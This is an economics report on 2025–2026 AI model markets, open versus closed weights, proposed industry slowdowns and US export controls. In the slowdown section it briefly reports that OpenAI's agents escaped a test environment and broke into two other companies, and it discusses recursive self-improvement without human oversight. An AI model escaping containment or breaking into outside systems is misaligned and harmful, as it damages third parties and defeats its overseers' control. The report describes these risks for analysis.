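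OpenRouter handles about 1 percent of that market or less, and other estimates of the market's size widen the range to $20 billion to $48 billion. A bigger problem is that test scores stand in for everything a buyer wants. A model that scores 72 when its rival scores 80 is 90 percent as good by this measure, but it makes 40 percent more mistakes. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the model with the lower price per token is not always cheaper to use.

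Most of the $24.8 billion would be a transfer from closed developers to buyers. Under the condition for investing, some frontier models would no longer be worth training if buyers switched en masse. Society would gain mainly from the extra use that lower prices bring, which the calculation leaves out because it holds use constant.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what would happen if open models disappeared and their users bought the cheapest closed model of equal quality. Spending across the whole market would rise by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, because closed developers sell cheap small models too. Some of the buyers who overpaid in 2025 could therefore have saved money by switching to a cheaper closed model.

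### Tokens and dollars in 2026

Two marketplaces publish enough data to follow the change: OpenRouter and the AI Gateway of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the gateway up to July, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers OpenRouter up to April.

| Marketplace | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
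|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter (*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*) | Up to April 2026 | About 45% | 15% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open, which leaves out Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. By 22 August the open share of its tokens had reached 62 percent, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The newest OpenRouter figures are for Chinese models, most of which have open weights. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and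 one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion.

If open models have a share t of tokens and a share s of spending, the price of an open token relative to a closed one is

(s ÷ t) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − t)).

For Vercel in July 2026, this gives (0.086 ÷ 0.36) ÷ (0.914 ÷ 0.64), or about a sixth. The ratio was also about a sixth in Nagle and Yue's data a year earlier, but at most a tenth on Vercel in June 2026. It rose between June and July because of two higher-priced open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which account for nearly all the growth in open models' share of spending.

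Token counts exaggerate the demand for some open models because companies have given away tokens for them. Dataconomy describes such promotions for MiniMax M2.5. Cheap tokens also attract bulk work that nobody would do at a higher price.

The capability gap between open and closed models has become small. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarises a report by Mozilla, gives Kimi K3, an open model, a score of 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index and Claude Opus 5, then the leader, 61. That was the smallest gap so far, but the gap widens whenever a closed developer releases a better model and narrows as open models catch up.

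### Six complementary assets

In 2024, before most of these data existed, Azoulay and colleagues used the LLaMA leak to argue that free weights alone do not let a newcomer compete with the owners of complementary assets. By the end of 2023, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from LLaMA, but customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

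The first asset on their list is the computing needed to train models. It remains expensive, as Anthropic's $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments suggest. A company whose own models are behind can also earn money from it, as SpaceX does by renting data-centre capacity to its competitors.

The second is serving capacity, which Moonshot lacked when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for a time because it could not meet demand. Its model was close to the frontier and customers wanted to pay for it, but Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve them all.

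Large developers can spread the cost of safety and governance procedures over more customers. Azoulay and colleagues compare these procedures with the European privacy rules of 2018, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. The security requirements of the EU's AI Act may have a similar effect, but they are too recent to show up in market shares.

Incumbents control benchmarks, the tests buyers use to compare models, less than any other asset. Outsiders such as Artificial Analysis run many of the best-known ones, and cost can keep closed models out of others. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents on construction finance. A full run costs $0.78 to $2.98 on an open model and $12 to $57 at the list prices of Claude models, so its public ranking includes only open models.

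Buying private training data is easier than building it, but Meta did not release its next frontier model until ten months after it invested in Scale AI.

The last asset is data from users, which a developer can use to improve its next model. A closed developer's own service handles every request, but DeepSeek never sees the requests that people send to other companies hosting its models. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up some of this data. Taboga doubts that closed developers will keep their advantage either, since distillation may let rivals acquire much of the benefit.

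Spending on Vercel fits the concentrated market that Azoulay and colleagues predicted, in which newcomers would mostly build applications on a few companies' models. The four largest frontier developers collected 89 percent of the spending in July 2026, down from at least 93 percent in each of the previous seven months. Azoulay and colleagues also hoped that one "rogue" technology giant would use openness against the others, and they had Meta in mind. Meta has since closed its best models, but there is more openness than they hoped for, because the most popular open models now come from several Chinese companies, only some of them giants.

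### Where the money goes

Hosting companies load free weights onto their own or rented chips and sell the tokens. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

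Chinese hosts compete little on price. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 of them in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests between them. Twenty-four offered at least one DeepSeek model. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5 percent of the developer's price. They differed far more in speed, reliability and the length of text they accepted. Slow answers made up less than 0.3 percent of responses at some hosts and almost 5 percent at others. When a request failed, some hosts returned an empty answer and reported it as a success.

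Buyers can still save money by shopping around. Li and colleagues found that about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cost 7,355 yuan at the official price and 4,577 yuan when routed to suitable hosts, or roughly 4.4 and 2.8 yuan per million tokens (about 60 and 40 US cents). Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which gains when routing looks useful, and they did not test whether the answers were equally good. A host can also compress a model to save on chips and sell it under the same name, so the developer's own service keeps some advantage with buyers who want to be sure which version they are getting.

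Cloud companies can profit from both open and closed models. Amazon and Google resell Claude, which is closed. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects open models to make up a steadily larger part of the work that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. He thinks open models will create more total value than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but that this value will be spread among many companies selling at commodity prices.

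Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after the release of DeepSeek R1, because lower prices led people to use AI more. NVIDIA's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025, just after the release, because investors thought cheaper models would need fewer chips.

After Kimi K3 came out, NVIDIA's shares fell 4.6 percent, Z.ai's (listed as Zhipu AI) fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax's fell 17.1 percent. Alibaba's fell only 0.7 percent and Xiaomi's rose 3.9 percent, although both companies also publish good open models. Taboga attributes the difference to complementary assets. Alibaba can sell its models together with cloud services, and Xiaomi can put them in its phones, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax depend on the models themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, because both periods overlapped with company earnings reports and the second also overlapped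 with renewed conflict between the United States and Iran.

Application builders gain directly from cheap tokens, though competition may force them to pass the saving on to their customers. A marketplace such as OpenRouter earns less per token when prices fall, because it takes 5.5 percent of what customers pay. That is about 10 cents per million tokens at the average closed price in 2025 and just over 1 cent at the average open price. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 percent between March and July 2026 as customers moved to Chinese open models. But traffic grew fast enough for its total revenue to rise.

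The company that releases the weights often earns the least for its effort. In one week of September 2025, buyers on OpenRouter spent about $76,000 on DeepSeek's models, part of which went to other hosts, and $2.7 million on Anthropic's. In July 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens at a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for little more than 1 percent of spending.

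Moonshot did better by charging more. It began selling Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens before publishing the weights, and its share of Vercel's spending quadrupled in a month to 2.3 percent. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a rival host would need many chips to offer it even after the release. A developer can thus earn money from free weights by being the first and most capable host, until others catch up.

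### Why buyers pay more for closed models

The most convincing explanation is that small differences in ability are worth a lot in some kinds of work, above all programming. At the average prices of 2025, a coding task that takes two million tokens would cost $3.72 on a closed model and $0.46 on an open one. The closed model makes up the difference if it saves two minutes for an engineer who costs $100 an hour.

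Small differences in an agent's accuracy per step become large differences in success on long tasks. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step finishes a 50-step task without error 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for an agent with 98 percent accuracy. Ordinary test scores may not show this. In *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 67 percent of tasks on a single attempt but only 38 percent when it had to succeed five times in a row.

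In July 2026, Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the money spent on coding agents on Vercel, while DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens. According to Interconnects, closed developers can design the model, the coding tool and the serving system together, whereas an open model has to work in many different settings. MiniMax M2.5 solved 80.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 percent, so either the test misses most of what buyers value in closed models or some buyers are overpaying.

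*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This is weaker evidence of loyalty to closed models than it is often taken to be, because it compares different models. Better models tend to cost more, so quality hides some of the effect of price.

In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Frank Nagle gives the cost of switching as a valid reason to stay with a closed model, and Li and colleagues found customers still using old Qwen versions well after better ones had appeared. On the marketplaces, though, buyers switch models often. Three quarters of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July 2026. Closed versions also lost market share quickly as customers switched, mostly to other closed models. Difficulty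 in switching therefore can't explain much of these buyers' preference for closed models, though it may matter more for companies that buy directly from a developer.

Trust is harder to measure. Nagle mentions worries about reliability, regulation and DeepSeek's Chinese ownership, and a mistaken belief that using an open model exposes private data. A company can run an open model on its own servers and send nothing outside. By July 2026 American companies were sending about 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Distrust clearly did not stop those companies, but the most cautious buyers are unlikely to use OpenRouter, and only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open model in production in June.

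Habit would explain why Nagle and Yue found that open models had 63 to 88 percent less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. But that gap includes every advantage that the tests did not measure. The rapid rise in the open share of Vercel's tokens, from 11 percent in April 2026 to 62 percent in late August, is also evidence against habit as a main cause. Where they could, buyers quickly gave up closed models for cheap bulk work, but they kept paying for them in coding.

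### Whether frontier capability becomes a commodity

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open models have already turned large pretrained models into a commodity, which would leave their developers with no lasting advantage. The best evidence is DeepSeek R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Grogan also notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, so a bigger pretraining run no longer guarantees a better model.

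Kimi K3 fits the claim much less well. Taboga compares the prices of leading models in July 2026 and what Artificial Analysis paid to run its full set of tests on each.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
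| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it writes so much more that running the full set of tests cost only 29 percent less. It also runs at half the speed. Free weights do not make a very large model cheap to run. GLM-5.2 is cheap, and before Kimi K3 arrived it scored about five points below the best closed model on the same index. The two closed models in the table cost five to eight times as much to test as GLM-5.2, and many buyers paid for them.

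The premium for the best models also grew as open models spread. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending on Vercel for 30 percent of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June. Part of the increase came because Claude Fable 5, its most expensive model, returned after three weeks off the market. Vercel values every request at list price, so discounts could make the true premium smaller.

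Google lost the most that month. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24 percent to 11 percent, with most of the lost share going to DeepSeek, and Google accounted for most of the drop in the four largest developers' share of spending. Grogan's claim therefore holds for a given level of capability some months after it first appears, and the effect is worst for developers whose products an open model can nearly match. A developer at the frontier can still charge a premium, but only for abilities that no open model has yet, and by Nagle and Yue's measure that lead lasted 13 weeks on average in early 2025.

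## Racing to replace each other's models: the 2026 proposals to slow down

A developer at the frontier can charge a premium only until its rivals catch up, so it has to develop the next model while the current one is still selling. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and Anthropic published its reply four days later. Both companies profit from the race they want to slow. Research on the economics of innovation is mixed on whether such races are too fast.

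### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The calculation begins with the error described earlier for distillation, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The average of this error over a test text is the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

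Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Their first principle is to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second, as quoted by Downes (2026) in a piece of the same title, is that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, considered this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal is incomplete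 because, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model after pretraining and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. If developers limited only loss, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan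 thinks might be more dangerous.

OpenAI's history supports him. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed the whole shift to reasoning models.

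The scores are also hard to compare between companies, since each measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a file equally well but one splits it into 10 percent fewer tokens, its total error is averaged over fewer tokens, so its loss is 1.00 when the other's is 0.90. That difference is more than two fifths of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. Measuring error per character would remove this distortion, but the developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

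Limits on computing power are the main alternative, and they have a similar weakness. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs to recent progress. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a staff member of METR, which tests frontier models, who preferred loss to computing power as the basis for limits for this reason.

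### Why a developer does not want to stop alone

Arrow's comparison of a monopolist with a new entrant, described in the first section, suggests that an established firm has a weak reason to innovate because its new product partly replaces its old one. Most of that disincentive disappears when rivals will soon make the old product obsolete anyway. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month and its successor would earn $120 million. The successor adds $20 million a month for a monopolist whose old model would have kept earning $100 million, but $90 million for a developer whose old model would soon have earned only $30 million because of rivals.

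Under the decay formula from the OpenRouter data, a developer with 27 percent of the market would fall to about 21 percent if it paused alone for six weeks, but only to about 25 percent if all developers of closed models paused together. Most of the loss from pausing alone would therefore come from other closed-model developers continuing.

Developers have nevertheless paused. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Altman and Brockman's proposal also mentions a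 pause in September, "at a real competitive cost".

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that even this short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next.

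Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If all of it were as easy to lose as revenue on OpenRouter, a delay that left Anthropic six weeks behind would cost it about $0.9 billion while its share was falling, and more until it caught up. The true cost is probably lower because many of its customers can't switch that quickly.

Amodei thinks some of that cost is recovered. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Safety practices are non-rival, like other knowledge, and in this case Anthropic wants the spillover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also draws others into a faster race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company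 could set the same example from second place.

### Uncaptured benefit and business stealing

A developer captures only part of the benefit of a new model, which leads to too little investment, but it also gains by taking customers from rivals (business stealing), which leads to too much. Michael Spence analysed both effects in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976).

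Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) showed that business stealing can bring too many firms into a market. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of an identical product at a price of p dollars, entering the market costs $100, and making a unit costs nothing. In the standard model where firms choose how much to sell, nine firms enter, and each sells 10 units at $10, which just covers its entry cost. The total benefit to buyers and firms, after entry costs, is $4,050. With four firms it would be $4,400, the highest for any number of firms. The ninth firm sells 10 units but raises total sales only from 88.9 to 90, so the other firms would have made almost nine of those ten sales without it.

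This result depends on the products being identical. When products differ, buyers gain from the variety, and Mankiw and Whinston found that there may be too few firms. Frontier models are close substitutes on some tasks but differ in coding ability, speed and style, so theory alone can't settle whether there are too many firms or too few.

Patent races add the element of time. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury had several firms each pay for research in the hope of being first to a discovery that only one of them can profit from. Spending more makes a firm likely to succeed sooner. If n equal firms each have a chance h per year of making the discovery, the prize is V and the interest rate is r, then entering the race is worth

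h × V ÷ (r + n × h)

to each firm, before the cost of the research.

Suppose the prize is $1 billion, the interest rate is 10 percent a year and h is 0.5. One firm alone expects to win $833 million. With a second firm, each expects $455 million, and their combined $909 million is higher than $833 million because the discovery comes sooner. If the research costs $300 million, the second firm enters and expects a profit of $155 million, but it adds only $76 million to the firms' combined expected winnings. The rest of its $455 million comes from the first firm's expected winnings.

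Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its own effort lowers the others' chances. He also found that free entry can bring in too many firms. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the discovery still arrives earlier.

Frontier AI has so far differed from the race Loury analysed, in which only the winner gets a prize. The firm that comes second still has a model to sell, and the winner's prize shrinks within months. Loury also assumed that the prize equals the full value of the discovery to society, which leaves out the uncaptured benefit that Spence emphasised. Whether firms invest too much or too little in AI models therefore depends on whether racing raises investment more than the uncaptured benefit lowers it.

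### An estimate from market shares

Zhang and colleagues estimated from shares on OpenRouter that business stealing is about 0.74 times the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. By this measure, the race leads to too little investment.

The ratio follows from the way customers choose in their demand model. Suppose a developer improves its model slightly while prices stay the same, and let B be the resulting benefit to buyers beyond what they pay. If developers set prices to maximise their own profits, the improving developer's profit also rises by B. It gains some customers from its rivals, who hold a share 1 − o − s of the market, where s is the share of each of several equally large developers and o is the share of everything else, mainly small and community-made models. The profit that rivals lose with each customer is larger when s is larger, in proportion to 1/(1 − s), since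 developers with more of the market charge a higher margin. The rivals' loss as a fraction of B is therefore

(1 − o − s) ÷ (1 − s).

With three developers at 27 percent each and 19 percent for everything else, this is (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or 0.54 ÷ 0.73, which is 0.74.

If B is $100 million, buyers gain $100 million, the developer gains $100 million and its rivals lose $74 million. Society gains $126 million in total. The developer will spend up to $100 million on the improvement, so it turns down improvements costing between $100 million and $126 million that would be worth making for society.

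| Share of other models (o) | Large developers | Share of each (s) | Business stealing as a fraction of buyers' unpaid benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 19% | 3 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 19% | 6 | 13.5% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 3 | 31.7% | 0.93 |

The fraction reaches 1 only when other models have no share. This kind of demand model therefore implies too little investment by construction, and the data determine only how large the shortfall is. A demand model in which new versions took customers mainly from close rivals could give a fraction above 1.

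The calculation also assumes that rivals don't respond, but in a race they do. Suppose each of the three developers can make the same improvement for $60 million. The table shows one developer's change in profit.

| Millions of dollars | Both rivals improve | Neither rival improves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer improves its model | −34 | +40 |
| The developer does not | −74 | 0 |

Improving is the better choice by $40 million in either case, so all three developers improve, and each ends up $34 million worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios compared the slowdown to. But buyers gain $300 million, far more than the $102 million the developers lose. On these numbers, an agreement to stop improving would resemble a cartel, because it would raise the developers' profits at their customers' expense.

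Competition authorities have punished agreements like this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Developers that want to slow down together therefore have good reason to do it under government supervision. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

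### Harm to third parties

This calculation counts only the effects on buyers, developers and rivals, and leaves out harm to anyone else from accidents, misuse or other causes. In the example, society gains $126 million from the improvement and the developer will spend up to $100 million on it. If the expected harm to others exceeds $26 million, the equivalent of a one-in-a-thousand chance of $26 billion in damage, the developer has an incentive to invest too much rather than too little.

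No one has a reliable estimate of that chance for frontier models, and the damage could be far larger than $26 billion. The finding that there is too little investment is therefore fragile, despite its precise figure. It holds for models that do little harm, probably including most of those on OpenRouter, but it provides almost no evidence about the most capable ones.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Rivals learn from each release, and people who use an application gain from the model inside it without appearing on OpenRouter. An improvement that made software easier to defend against attack would also benefit third parties. The balance may differ between two models that cost the same, which is an argument for judging releases by what the models can do rather than by what their developers spend.

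### Trading safety for speed

Rivals can also affect how carefully each developer works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

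A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and it then expects about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It therefore overtakes whenever e × s is greater than Δ, and the leader can stay in front only by keeping its own safety to

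s = Δ ÷ e,

or to 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

Spillovers make this worse. If the follower closes half of the gap by distillation or theft, the lead falls to 0.1, and the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. Protecting weights better could therefore reduce the pressure to neglect other precautions, since a leader with a secure lead can go slowly with less risk of being overtaken. Amodei's decision to delay a training run to improve security is consistent with that reasoning.

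Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A leader that knows it is only just ahead cuts back on safety, while one that doesn't know may be more careful. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal, because shared loss figures would show each developer how close its rivals are. But developers already learn a great deal from one another's releases, and they couldn't agree on a limit without a measure like this. The extra information may do little harm if it makes a binding agreement possible, but otherwise it could make the race more dangerous.

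The model assumes that a single winner takes everything and that a disaster ruins everyone. The market so far looks different, because the leaders change often and several developers earn money at once. The single-winner assumption would become more realistic if the first developer to automate AI research could use each model to build a better one faster than its rivals could follow. Both companies' proposals address that possibility. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid such recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

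### Returns on ordinary research

The evidence suggests that firms in most industries do too little research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, 2013) used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to separate the benefit that a firm's research gives to other firms from the customers it takes from them. The paper measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, based on the fields in which they held patents, and in the market, based on the industries in which they sold. IBM, for instance, was close to Intel in technology, but its products competed mainly with Apple's.

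A firm's productivity and market value tend to rise when firms with similar technology do more research, but its market value tends to fall when its competitors do. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen checked that research was the cause by using changes in tax credits, which altered firms' research spending for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They estimated that research returned about 21 percent a year to the firm that paid for it and 55 percent to society.

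Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found private returns of about 14 percent and social returns of about 58 percent. On this evidence, business stealing occurs, but knowledge spillovers are much larger.

How far this applies to frontier AI is uncertain. The social return in these studies is high partly because many firms that learn from a piece of research do not compete with the firm that did it. Frontier developers, however, have similar technology and products. A rival that learns from a model's answers uses that knowledge to take the developer's customers, so the spillover that benefits society also reduces the developer's reason to invest. This suggests a larger shortfall in private investment than in ordinary research.

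The studies measure returns by what firms produce, however, so they would miss most harm to outsiders. That omission is small for a better printer but could be very large for a model that can find thousands of flaws in other people's software. The high social returns on past research are good evidence against slowing AI in general, but they do not show whether a particular capability is safe to release.

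### The difficulty of keeping an agreement

If the three developers in the earlier example agree to stop improving their models, but one secretly keeps improving at the usual pace of the frontier, the demand estimates imply the following market shares when that developer releases its new model.

| Length of secret progress | Share of the developer that broke the agreement | Share of each rival |
|---|---|---|
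| None | 27% | 27% |
| Six weeks | 34% | 24% |
| Three months | 43% | 21% |
| Six months | 60% | 15% |

Because weights are scalable, the developer could serve its new customers as fast as it could get chips. Its rivals would resume training once they saw the new model, and a lead of a few months is less tempting than a permanent one. But training takes time, so the rivals could not retaliate at once. If the developer used the secret model only for its own research, they might not notice at all.

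A developer that cancels a training run saves the cost of the run, but one that withholds a finished model has already spent that money and gives up all the revenue. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to keep if it applies before training, which requires a good forecast of the result. Training loss is a useful measure for such an agreement because developers can predict it fairly well from smaller runs.

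Developers would also have to keep paying for chips under long contracts during a pause. Anthropic's commitments average about $8 billion every six weeks in the year after September 2026. While chips are scarce, the company could recover much of this by using idle training chips to serve customers, but that would be harder if every developer paused at once.

Carried-forward capability is the hardest thing to limit. Judging by the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, final training runs take only about a tenth of research computing. A ban on larger runs would let developers use the rest for data, experiments and methods, and what they learned would not show up in perplexity until they trained another model. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so developers that continued this research through a one-year pause could get about three times as much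 from the same training budget. Much of the delayed progress would then arrive at once when the pause ended. Anthropic's 14-day wait is aimed at part of this problem, since it limits how a finished model contributes to the next, but two weeks is short. Reece quotes Amodei comparing it with a period of more than 60 days that he discusses elsewhere in the essay.

Companies outside the agreement would benefit by taking some of the members' customers, as the estimates for a joint pause indicate. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier and become widely available. But outside companies might also slow down, because those that rely on distilling frontier models would have less to learn once the frontier stopped moving. How much they would slow depends on how much distillation contributes to their progress, which is disputed.

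*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to reduce these leaks through a coalition of governments, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing used in training, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. So it would cover carried-forward capability as well as training runs. Its proponents acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could weaken it, and Kaplan's figures on training show that this is already a problem for limits on computing.

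Members of any agreement would also have to check on one another, which can spread what they know. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is an example of Arrow's paradox, because rivals can't tell whether a developer is keeping its promise without seeing the research, and once they have seen it they can use it.

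An outside inspector that sees everything and publishes only a verdict would avoid the paradox, provided all sides trust it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's proposals for legislation include evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. These evaluators would leave with valuable know-how, as departing engineers do, so a company would want to restrict where they could work next.

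## Controlling weights by law: US export controls in 2025 and 2026

A government can limit a model's spread without waiting for developers to agree among themselves. The United States has tried this twice under its export laws. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the weights of the largest closed models, but a new administration dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreigners, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

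### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies may need a licence to export. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list. The new entry, 4E091, classed these weights as computer technology, so the rule treated them much as the law treats a blueprint.

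A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips under American control. BIS feared that advanced models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

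The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. The threshold was about two and a half times the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open model.

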